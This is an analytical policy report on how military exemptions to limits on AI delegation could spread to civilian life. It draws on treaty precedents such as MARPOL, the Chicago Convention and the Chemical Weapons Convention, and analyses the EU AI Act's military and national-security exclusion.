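In the machine tool case, the armed forces paid for something that civilian industry did not yet want. Today's leading AI models come from commercial firms, and the American military buys them. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Anthropic supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. That month the Pentagon also announced new AI tools for battle management and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said "an interoperable network of AI agents", programs that carry out tasks with some independence, would give commanders information faster. He said human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

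The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, goes further, describing a future in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. It gives the speed of war and adversaries' progress as reasons. This weakens the objection that commanders will be slow to automate, at least at the level of policy. However, the doctrine is a statement of intent and does not show how much units in the field have handed over to AI. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

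In software development, too, the military is following civilian practice, but with conditions. Under a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, its departments are to use AI to automate parts of software development, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. For approved tools, officials also want contracts to guarantee that suppliers will not use government data or prompts to train models outside the department.

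The ban on training limits one way the technology could spread to civilian firms, because a supplier cannot use what soldiers type to improve its commercial product. The record-keeping rule might spread a useful practice, since a supplier that has to document its models for the Pentagon could offer the same record to a hospital or a bank at little extra cost. Military influence does not always reduce human control, since in this case the exempt user has kept a human check that a civilian limit might not require.

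Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he wanted to create an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The command is supposed to reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gives the command the mission of working with industry to build low-cost unmanned systems in large numbers, and sets a deadline of 31 December for discussing its purchasing powers with Congress. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has.

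The command is still mostly a plan, but it is closer to the Air Force's machine tool programme than the Pentagon's purchases of commercial AI models are. A single large buyer with its own purchasing powers could decide what kinds of drones and robots its suppliers learn to make cheaply, and those suppliers might later sell similar machines to farms, warehouses or the police. The Pentagon has less influence over general-purpose AI models because their makers have so many other customers.

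Since 2022 Ukraine's military has rapidly adopted small drones in large numbers, many of them consumer models or machines assembled from commercial parts. Some now carry software that steers them to a target after jamming has cut the radio link to the pilot. A person still chooses the target and the software controls only the last part of the flight, so the delegation is partial. Jamming gives armies a reason to automate that most civilian users do not have, so it is uncertain whether the software will spread to civilian drones. Manufacturers might adapt it for deliveries or inspections in places with poor radio signals.

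Bloomberg, Harper and Vincent describe what the Pentagon is buying and planning. None of them reports that a civilian firm automated a task or changed a commercial product because the military wanted it to. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that these changes are not happening, since the contracts and the conversations behind them may be secret. Numerically controlled machines also took about two decades to become cheap enough for ordinary factories, so the effects of decisions made in 2026 might not be visible yet.

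For general-purpose AI, the evidence suggests that technology spreads mainly from civilian firms to the military, so an exemption is less likely to increase civilian delegation by supplying new technology. The incentive in the worked game is no weaker, however, because a government whose army depends on civilian AI has a reason to loosen the civilian limit. The military may come to lead in drones and robots, and drafters should expect the exemption to have more direct effects there.

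### Signs a monitor could track

A monitor cannot see inside military systems, but much of the spread to civilian life would pass through civilian firms and public agencies, which can keep records. The machine tool and police cases suggest what those records should contain.

| What to track | What to record | What would suggest that it is spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Contract specifications | Whether a military buyer rules out designs that leave a person in charge | The supplier stops offering those designs to civilian customers |
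| Equipment in private workplaces | Machines and software that defence money paid for | Firms use them for commercial orders |
| Standards and certifications | Programming standards, security approvals and records of AI models | Civilian buyers receive or start to require the same ones |
| Shared suppliers | Firms that sell the same AI system to military and civilian customers | A feature made for the military appears in the civilian version |
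| Staff | Moves from military AI units to firms or police forces | The new employer copies the unit's procedures |
| Transfers to police | Each item, the agency that holds it, and any return or disposal | Software makes decisions that officers used to make |

Contract specifications deserve the most attention, because the Air Force's budget changed in 1955, long before ordinary factories did. Anyone counting only finished machines in civilian use would have missed the budget change. Specifications for drones and robots will probably be easier to obtain than those for targeting software, since manufacturers need them to bid.

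Staff moves are easy to count but hard to interpret. Moretti and colleagues note that Silicon Valley companies recruit from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. The November memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the American services on career fields in robotics, which could produce more people that civilian firms want to hire. But an engineer who leaves the military may bring technical skill to a new employer without any military habit of delegation. A monitor would need to check whether the employer's rules on human approval changed after the hiring.

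Firms with military contracts may automate faster because they are larger or more advanced. Moretti and colleagues compared each French firm with its own record in other years, and the same method would help separate the effect of a contract from those differences. It requires data from before the contracts begin. For the Autonomous Warfare Command, that means asking drone and robot makers now, well before October 2027, which tasks they leave to people.

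## Choosing what the exemption attaches to: lessons from ships, aircraft and the environment

How far an exemption reaches into civilian life depends on whether the drafter defines it by owner, purpose, object or activity. Treaties on pollution, aviation, climate and chemical weapons have used all of these for decades, long enough to see how armed forces behaved under them.

Suppose an army hospital also treats soldiers' families, and uses software to decide which patients a doctor sees first. An exemption by owner covers that software because the army runs it. An exemption by purpose does not, since treating a child is not defence. It would, however, cover a private contractor's program for scheduling ammunition deliveries. An exemption by object covers listed things, such as missile guidance software, whoever holds them. An exemption by activity depends on what people are doing at the time,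 so software that identifies targets might be exempt in combat but subject to the rules during training. Real clauses often combine these approaches.

### Warships and the duty that remains

The 1973 International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) limits what ships may discharge. Article 3(3) excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and any other ship that a state owns or operates, as long as the state is using that ship only for non-commercial government work. For a government cargo ship, the exclusion therefore depends on both owner and purpose, and it ends when the ship takes on commercial freight.

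Each state must still take measures so that the excluded ships act consistently with the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable", provided that the measures do not impair the ships' operations. Article 236 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) uses almost the same words for all of that convention's rules on protecting the marine environment, and also covers state aircraft. Both clauses are weak because each state decides for itself what is practicable and need not tell anyone what it decided. Article 298 of the law of the sea convention also allows a state to keep disputes about its military activities out of compulsory settlement.

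Some navies nevertheless took the duty seriously. Newell, in *Garbage Pollution*, reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence endorsed a policy of complying with the international garbage rules that came into force on 31 December 1988. The Royal Navy already had a practical reason to clean up, because some countries had stricter rules of their own and a warship that discharged sewage in their harbours risked a diplomatic incident or a cancelled visit. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Afloat Pollution Prevention*, the U.S. Navy stopped using tributyltin, a toxic ingredient of hull paint, long before a treaty banned it. These are the navies' own accounts, but they suggest that an exempt force may follow civilian rules when it depends on access to places where those rules apply.

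An exclusion for warships also works partly because outsiders can recognise them. Article 29 of the law of the sea convention, quoted in Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity*, defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that bears external marks of its nationality. An officer whose name appears in the service list must command it, and its crew must be under naval discipline. It does not have to carry weapons. The boundary is less clear for the other ships the exclusion covers because, as Ronzitti points out, the convention does not define naval auxiliaries.

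### How Congress applied the plastics ban to the Navy

The best-documented attempt to narrow one of these exclusions concerns garbage from ships. Annex V of MARPOL bans ships from dumping plastics anywhere at sea, and restricts other garbage near land and in "special areas" such as the Baltic. The 1980 American law implementing MARPOL exempted the Navy. In 1987 Congress reversed this and told the Navy to comply by 31 December 1993, or to report by the end of 1991 if it could not. *Pollution Prevention* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes what followed.

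The Navy reported in August 1993, twenty months late and four months before the deadline. It asked for five more years, permission to dump processed waste in special areas if the waste was not plastic and did not float, and exemptions for submarines. In November Congress moved the main deadline for surface ships to the end of 1998 but refused to change the requirements. It gave surface ships until 2000 to meet the rules for special areas, and submarines until 2008.

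Navy officials argued that warships differ from civilian ships because they stay at sea for long periods with large crews, and sailors have to repair the equipment themselves. GAO compared them with other ships that had the same problems. The Coast Guard's two polar icebreakers spent six months at a time at sea and had little storage space, while ocean-going cruise ships carried large numbers of passengers and produced a great deal of waste. By 1994 the Navy had spent about $52 million on four kinds of equipment built to its own specifications, and had cancelled, suspended or scaled back three of them.

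The aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* had shown that a warship could dump less plastic using what it already had on board. During a deployment that began in March 1993, its log recorded no plastics thrown overboard, partly because the crew burned them. In August, responding to environmental groups, headquarters ordered ships to stop burning plastics at sea but offered no alternative. Within days the ship was logging plastics discharges, because of that order rather than the demands of combat.

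When Congress extended the deadline, it added a timetable (recorded in a note in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title). The Navy had to install the first plastics processor, a machine that shreds and melts plastic into disks for storage, by July 1996. It then had to equip 25 percent of the ships that needed one by March 1997, half by July 1997, 75 percent by July 1998 and all of them by the end of that year. It also had to publish the names of the equipped ships. The Department of Defense (1996) listed ten by 1 October 1996. Two years later, the Navy's notice in the Federal Register (1998) listed 177, or 94 percent of the ships that needed the machine. The Navy finished installing them that December, on time.

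Congress succeeded, though more slowly than the final count suggests. The Navy had planned in 1987 to install its equipment by 1998, and it ended up with roughly that date. Congress also gave way on other waste. *Environmental Analysis of U.S. Navy Submarine Solid Waste Discharges* (1997) records that the defence act for fiscal 1997 relaxed the special-area rule for processed Navy waste, which was close to what the Navy had asked for in 1993. But Congress kept the ban on plastics, where it had one clear prohibition, a machine that could meet it and a published count of ships.

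The current text of U.S. Congress' *Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships* (2021) exempts a Navy ship from the garbage rules only if it has unique military design, construction, manning or operating requirements and cannot comply fully, either because no technology allows it or because compliance would impair its operations. Navy ownership alone is no longer enough. The Navy decides whether a ship meets these conditions, but even a ship that does may not dump plastics. The restrictions lapse in wartime or a declared national emergency.

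GAO's comparison with icebreakers and cruise ships may be the most useful part of this history for AI. If an army claims that it has too little time to keep a person in some decision, a drafter can ask how ambulance dispatchers or air traffic controllers manage. The army should have to answer, and sometimes it will have a good reason, such as deliberate jamming of its radios, which ambulance services don't face.

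American regulators later took a different approach to other discharges. In *Uniform National Discharge Standards for Vessels of the Armed Forces* (1998), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Defense jointly proposed which discharges from military vessels to control. Separate standards of this kind let a regulator take military needs into account without giving up its role.

### Aircraft and the duty of due regard

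The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, applies to civil aircraft but not to state aircraft, which under Article 3 include those "used in military, customs and police services". The exclusion depends on how an aircraft is used, so on a plain reading a helicopter that the police rent from a private company is a state aircraft while they use it. Governments must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their state aircraft.

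The same treaty has a rule that attaches to objects. Under Article 35 of the Chicago Convention, aircraft on international flights may not carry "munitions of war or implements of war" over a state without its permission. Each state decides what those words cover. This is a restriction and not an exemption, but two governments can define the listed objects differently in either case.

Governments also disagree about due regard. Maluf-Mas (2025) explains that American military aircraft follow civil procedures in international airspace when practicable, but on sensitive missions crews may disregard air traffic controllers and take responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. China interprets due regard as prohibiting foreign military operations in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. In 2001 an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese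 fighter collided near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. In 2023 two Russian jets intercepted an American drone, which then crashed into the Black Sea. Russia complained that the drone had been flying without its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar and other aircraft.

Maluf-Mas wants the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, to set rules on transponders, contact with controllers and minimum distances. These rules would make compliance with the duty much easier to check, but they might not have prevented either incident, because the governments also disagreed about whether the American aircraft had any right to be there.

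The gap also affects airliners. In December 2025, the pilot of a JetBlue flight from Curaçao to New York reported a near miss with a US Air Force tanker flying with its transponder off (Rugaber 2025, *JetBlue flight near Venezuela avoids midair collision with U.S. Air Force tanker*).

A much worse accident drew attention to an exemption in American domestic law. On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. American rules require aircraft in crowded airspace to broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out, except on a "sensitive government mission". The Army left the system off for security reasons even though the helicopter was on a training flight, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. Roll Call's *NDAA makes exceptions on DC military flight restrictions*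 (2025) reports that the helicopter had sent no ADS-B Out data to a ground station for 730 days, although investigators could not tell at first whether someone had switched the system off or it had failed.

The exemption was only part of the cause. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed a combination of factors, including a helicopter route too close to a runway, an overloaded control tower and the Army's failure to warn pilots about instrument errors. An Army investigation released in October 2026 found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", as quoted in Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

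Congress has since tried to define the exempt activity more tightly. Under the *ROTOR Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, a training flight in the airspace immediately around busy airports would not count as a "sensitive government mission" unless it was for a national security event. A defence bill in December 2025 was weaker. According to the helicopter magazine Vertical, it required military aircraft around Washington to broadcast their position but allowed waivers. The safety board objected that military departments could keep flying training missions there as they had before the crash. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that by 18 November 2026, nearly two years after the crash, the two chambers had agreed on new equipment for civilian aircraft but were still negotiating the military provisions.

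An exemption by activity is narrow only if the activity is narrowly defined. "Sensitive" describes how much secrecy a mission needs, and the people who fly it have an incentive to apply the term broadly. The ROTOR Act limits their discretion by naming what does not count, such as routine training. MARPOL's rules on air pollution are also carefully drafted. *MARPOL Annex VI Regulation 3* allows emissions needed to keep a ship safe or rescue people. It also allows emissions that result from damage to a ship, but only if the crew took reasonable precautions and the owner or master did not cause the damage intentionally or recklessly.

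### Military emissions in the climate treaties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Decision 2/CP.3, adopted alongside it, excluded emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter from national totals. It also excluded emissions from fuel sold for international shipping and aviation, which countries report separately. Emissions from domestic bases and exercises still counted, so the exemption covered particular activities rather than the military as a whole. American negotiators had pressed for military protections, and these stayed in the rules even though the United States never ratified the protocol.

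The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not exempt the military, but each country sets its own target and can decide how to treat its armed forces within it. Reporting is also uneven, because a government may combine military fuel with other categories or withhold details as confidential. An army's emissions can therefore formally fall under a limit without anyone outside the government being able to see how large they are.

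In 2022, Stuart Parkinson of Scientists for Global Responsibility and Linsey Cottrell of the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated that militaries account for about 5.5 percent of global emissions, with a range of roughly 3 to 7 percent. This is the most widely cited estimate. They had usable data from only a few countries, so they extrapolated from the number of military personnel and added an allowance for supply chains. They left out emissions from fires, destroyed buildings and reconstruction after wars, which would raise the figure.

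The estimate also isn't the size of the gap in the climate treaties, because much of it comes from factories that make military equipment, which countries already count in their industrial totals. Similarly, a figure for everything that armies do with AI would overstate what an exemption covers if suppliers remain under the civilian rules, while a figure for weapons alone would understate it.

### Treaties that cover armed forces and permit some uses

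The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has no blanket military exemption. It restricts the production and consumption of the chemicals, regardless of who uses them. The limits affected armed forces, which used halon gases to put out fires in ships, aircraft and tanks, and other controlled chemicals as solvents.

A user who cannot manage without a controlled chemical can ask for an "essential use" exemption. Under Decision IV/25 of 1992, the use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and have no feasible and acceptable alternative. The applicant's government must also show that existing stocks cannot meet the need. A technical panel assesses the request, and the treaty's members decide how much to allow and for how long. In the 1990s they let the United States make limited amounts of a solvent for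 solid rocket motors, including those of the Titan, a launcher that carried military satellites. They approved no essential-use production of halons in developed countries for 1994, when the ban there began, because they judged recycled stocks sufficient.

The US Navy adjusted to the limit by keeping a strategic reserve of halon for existing ships and designing new ones to use other fire-fighting systems. It also worked with private companies to develop a water-based cleaner for oxygen equipment, which replaced about a million pounds a year of a controlled solvent. Civilian divers and aerospace firms began to use the cleaner too. Military practice spread to civilian life in a helpful way here because the limit covered the military. This may have been an easier problem than AI, since a substitute solvent does not put a navy at a disadvantage against a rival.

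The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with armed forces directly. Each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, Article II defines a chemical weapon by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the convention permits, and the type and quantity must fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are:

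- industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful uses
- protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses the usual burden. MARPOL exempts warships by default, whereas the convention covers armies and requires them to fit their use of chemicals into a short list of permitted purposes. It also limits quantities, including one tonne per country for the most dangerous chemicals, and allows inspectors to check countries' declarations.

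The list still left room for dispute. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a gas derived from fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia treated this as law enforcement, one of the permitted purposes. In 2021 the convention's members voted, against Russian opposition, that using such drugs as an aerosol is not consistent with that purpose. Narrowing the meaning of "law enforcement" took nineteen years, but the members had a list to argue over and a body that could reinterpret it.

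### What carries over to software

A warship has a hull, a flag and a commander named in a service list. An AI model has none of these, and the same model can draft letters for a bank and summarise intelligence reports on the same day. Automation is already loosening the older definitions. In a message to commanders, the U.S. Navy asserts that sovereign immunity, the protection of state vessels from foreign search and arrest, extends to unmanned vessels and aircraft. It bases the claim on ownership and non-commercial use, which an uncrewed boat can satisfy, rather than on a crew under naval discipline.

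Exempting systems by owner suits software worst. Armies often license models that a supplier owns and sometimes runs on its own computers, so an exemption for systems "owned or operated by" the armed forces could cover too little or, if a court reads it broadly, the supplier's whole service. It would also cover the army's payroll and hospital systems, just as exemption by owner once covered the Navy's rubbish. A list of exempt objects would go out of date with each new model, and a firm could get an ordinary model onto the list by relabelling it. The test that Congress wrote for ships is more promising because it depends on whether a particular system can comply.

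An exemption based on purpose can work if it applies to each use of a model and not to the model itself. The state would then have to declare its purpose before the use begins, since the purpose cannot be determined from the software. A short list of permitted military uses, patterned on the Chemical Weapons Convention, would keep all other uses under the limit.

Exempting activities suits limits on delegation best, because those limits govern decisions rather than devices. A rule could exempt the interception of incoming missiles, for example, while covering the choice of targets for a planned strike. Software can also log when an exempt activity begins and ends. But the Black Hawk case shows the risk of letting the exempt unit decide which activities qualify.

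| Exemption by | What it leaves out of the limit | How states abused or narrowed it | How well it carries over to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner: state ships under MARPOL and the law of the sea | Everything the state runs, including routine work | Navies could go on dumping plastics; Congress set deadlines for the US Navy | Badly, because suppliers own and may run the models |
| Purpose: state aircraft under the Chicago Convention; permitted uses under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Any use that serves the stated purpose | Governments disputed "due regard"; Russia stretched "law enforcement" and other members narrowed it | Fairly well, if the state declares a purpose for each use |
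| Object: warships; US Navy ships that cannot comply | Things that meet a definition, whatever their task | Congress added a test for each ship and kept the plastics ban for all of them | Badly as a list, better as a test for each system |
| Activity: UN operations under Kyoto; "sensitive" flights in the United States | One kind of operation while it lasts | The Army flew training missions without broadcasting its position; Congress is trying to exclude such flights | Best, if logs record the activity and someone outside the unit checks them |

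## Drawing the line between exempt and covered uses

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems by purpose, so it is a good test of whether purpose can mark a boundary once software changes hands. The Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions for reasons other than health or safety. It permits uses it calls high-risk on conditions that include human oversight, so it limits delegation. Most duties fall on a system's provider, which develops it and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it.

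### The wording, phrase by phrase

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reprints Article 2(3) with the recitals that explain it. The article first leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It then excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that stay outside the EU if people inside the EU use their output only for those purposes. An example would be a targeting service that runs on American computers for a European army.

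The words "in so far" in the EU AI Act's military exclusion tie it to each use. The same facial recognition system can be exempt when a military intelligence unit runs it and covered when a city police force does. According to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Commission first proposed to exclude systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A supplier could have argued from that wording that a system built for an army stayed exempt permanently. The final article dropped "developed", but Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) still uses the word to explain the exclusion in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A police force that relied on that explanation could wrongly conclude that a former army system needs no check.

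The word "exclusively" restricts sellers more than armies. A supplier that offers a product for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that sells remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, for both police and national-security work. Under Recital 24, however, this should not stop armed forces and intelligence agencies from using such a product for their own purposes, and that use falls outside the Act. An army therefore has no obligations under the Act for how it uses a civilian product it has bought, modified or not.

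The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" means that the exemption depends on the purpose of the use, whoever is acting. A company that an intelligence agency hires to identify people in live video for intelligence purposes is exempt, just as the agency is. The Act does cover software that ranks soldiers' children for treatment in an army hospital, because its purpose is medical.

Recital 24 also covers a military system that someone later uses, "temporarily or permanently", for civilian, policing or humanitarian work. The system then comes under the Act, and whoever puts it to the new use must make sure it complies. The Commission's guidelines require that check before the new use begins. That user usually knows less about the system than the army that ordered it. A recital explains a law but cannot create a duty on its own, so a court would have to derive this duty from the words "exclusively"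 and "in so far" in the article.

Neither the article nor the recital defines "military" or "defence". ECNL pointed out during the negotiations that the EU treaties refer to operations with "military or defence implications", which suggests that the two words mean different things. It also asked whether a military force that uses facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission has a military purpose. Recital 24 now lists humanitarian purposes among those that the Act covers, but it does not mention peacekeeping.

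### When the duties apply

A use that falls outside the exclusion may still face few rules in force, because most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed their start dates from August 2026 and August 2027, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the new ones.

| Date | What applies from then |
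|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, which authorities could enforce from 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, including policing, border control and managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
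| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in the EU's large police and migration databases, if it was in place before August 2027 |

Other older high-risk systems come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. The draft guidelines, on which the Commission consulted from 19 May to 23 June 2026, still give 2 August 2026 as the cutoff between old and new systems.

There is little official guidance on the exclusion. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, cover it in seven paragraphs. The general part of the 2026 draft does not interpret Article 2(3), although the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes from one company or user to the next. Regulators have not tested the line in practice either. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement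 action.

### Four systems under the test

Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to a defence ministry that uses it to summarise intelligence reports. The ministry's use is exempt, but the company has to comply with the Act because its product is not exclusively military. Its duties for the hospital sales depend partly on how it describes the product. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if the company presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in one line of the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A hospital that turns an ordinary model into a tool for ranking emergency patients may itself take on the provider's duties.

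Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, expects in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that companies serving both civilian and military markets will have to develop at least two kinds of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems too strong, since Recital 24 lets a ministry use a compliant product. A company needs a second version only if the ministry wants something that the compliant one cannot do.

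The main clause leaves another gap because it excludes "AI systems", whereas the Act's exclusions for scientific research name both AI systems and AI models. The Act puts separate duties on companies that sell general-purpose models, so on a literal reading those duties would still apply to a company that sold such a model only to armies. A government would argue that the opening sentence on national security removes the duties. Neither the recital nor the Commission's paragraphs on the exclusion settle the point.

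If an army lends the police a surveillance system bought to watch its bases, the army's use is exempt, but the Act covers the system from the first day of police use. If the system recognises faces live in public places, the police may use it only for purposes the Act allows, such as finding a kidnapping victim. They also need a national law that permits it and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a judge or independent authority. These rules already apply, while those on documentation, data quality and human oversight start in December 2027. If the army had the system before the cut-off for older systems, the police could argue that they have until August 2030 to comply with them.

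It is less clear whether the police can keep the exemption by declaring a national-security purpose. *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, concludes that they can if the purpose is genuine, because the exemption depends on the use and not the agency. Even a force that accepts that the Act applies may be unable to comply, because the manufacturer had no duty under the Act to document the training data and the army may refuse to release any records that exist.

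The third system is an AI agent that schedules workers in a defence contractor's factory. The Act probably covers it, because organising shifts is managing labour, whatever the factory makes. The agent is high-risk if it assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, or monitors their performance. An agent that only matches shifts to machines and holiday requests is probably not high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the draft guidelines human involvement does not remove high-risk status, so having a supervisor approve each schedule makes no difference.

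A contractor that makes only ammunition could argue that its scheduler serves defence exclusively. The phrase about entities supports that argument, and "defence purposes" is undefined. *AI governance for defense and national security*, a page by the compliance software company Modulos, treats recruitment tools on a defence firm's civilian side as covered but doesn't settle whether those on the military side are. But Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion by citing international law on the use of force, which doesn't address a worker's objection to a schedule. The EU's Court of Justice also interprets security exceptions to EU law strictly. If the contractor's argument succeeded, every supplier to an army could claim the same exemption for its payroll. Even then, Article 2(11) would let governments protect the workers through national law or collective agreements.

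A tool that recommends targets to an army officer is the clearest of the four cases. It is exempt whether or not a person makes the decision, because the exclusion does not depend on how much the army delegates. *First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* defends this result on the ground that autonomous weapons need international rather than regional rules. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, answer that the law of armed conflict is enforced years later, if at all, which is too late to help the victims.

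Whether the Act applies is in doubt only when the tool is used off the battlefield. Soldiers who use the same image analysis to find earthquake survivors come under the Act because their purpose is humanitarian, although they have few obligations unless the use is on the high-risk list. A coastguard that uses it to pick out boats carrying migrants is doing border control, which the Act also covers.

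### Intelligence agencies and the Court of Justice

The dispute over the national-security half of the exclusion began with telephone records. On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided two sets of cases about laws requiring telecoms companies to store or hand over data showing who contacted whom, when and from where. In *Privacy International*, British law required companies to pass such data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The barrister Knight (2020) explains that the British tribunal that hears complaints about those agencies had held that these transfers lay wholly outside EU law. *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital-rights group, concerned French and Belgian rules on storing data. *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2020) reports that it also dealt with automated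 analysis of the data. It therefore comes close to a case about AI.

Governments defending laws that required private companies to process data relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The CJEU (2020) ruled that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications still applied because the laws imposed duties on companies, and that a national-security aim alone cannot release a state from EU law. The directive does not cover what an intelligence agency does itself without imposing such duties.

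The Court then applied the directive and found that states may not order companies to store or transmit everyone's data indiscriminately. It allowed an exception where a state faces a serious threat to national security, if the measure is temporary and limited to what is strictly necessary. States therefore kept much of the power they wanted, but had to justify using it to a judge.

Critics say that Article 2(3) of the AI Act undoes the Court's distinction between what a state does alone and what it does through private companies. The Act exempts both, "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act. In 2021, after losing in court, member states had sought a similar clause in a proposed privacy regulation.

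In an earlier case about airlines that passed passenger data to the American authorities, the CJEU had found the transfer outside EU data protection law. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the court explained that the directive in force at the time of the airline case had excluded processing for public security "in a general way", whereas the directive on electronic communications did not. EU lawmakers can therefore write a wider exclusion, and Article 2(3) looks more like the older directive. The rulings establish that the EU may regulate companies that work for intelligence agencies, but not that it must.

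Constantino and van der Linden make the more modest claim that the treaty did not require lawmakers to exempt national security from the Act. This claim is easier to defend because it does not depend on the Court striking anything down. It also matters politically because Recital 24 cites the treaty as one reason for the exclusion.

Governments also have practical arguments for reading the exclusion widely. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* records the British tribunal's fears about applying EU conditions to bulk data. The tribunal feared that prior authorisation could keep agencies from responding to a threat, that telling people an agency had used their data could be dangerous, and that a ban on sending data outside the EU could interfere with treaties with allies. Other national courts doubted whether states could do without the bulk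 data, according to eucrim.

A purpose test also treats large and small states alike when they use AI. Many agencies cannot build advanced systems themselves, as Vogiatzoglou acknowledges. If hiring a company brought an agency under the Act, the exclusion would benefit large states with their own engineers more than small ones that have to buy.

Agencies may also already have rules of their own. Constantino and van der Linden describe the Dutch intelligence law of 2017, which requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithms, and accept that these requirements may be much the same as the Act's conditions. But they doubt that the argument holds for states with a record of questionable intelligence practices. ECNL adds that the Act's requirements are basic and mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure. An agency has little reason to want a system that lacks these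 qualities. Operational fears are a stronger argument against requiring advance notice and approval than against requiring testing.

Data protection law fills part of the gap. Article 2(7) leaves it in force, and under the 2020 rulings it applies when an agency's system relies on data that private companies process. It includes rights concerning decisions that software makes alone, so an exempt system may still face another limit on delegation. However, states can restrict those rights for national security. According to Vogiatzoglou, the systems outside data protection law are those that use no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU.

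### Police, borders and the meaning of national security

The exclusion covers national security but not public security. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court defined national security as a state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Public security covers the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances and serious crime. A threat to national security must be more serious than these risks, and either present or foreseeable. The Court has since ruled that road safety and the administration of justice do not count as national security.

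The Act's definition of law enforcement, reproduced with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, includes protection against threats to public security. The Act therefore covers the ordinary work of police forces. According to the Commission, it also covers the EU's police agency, Europol, and its border agency, Frontex.

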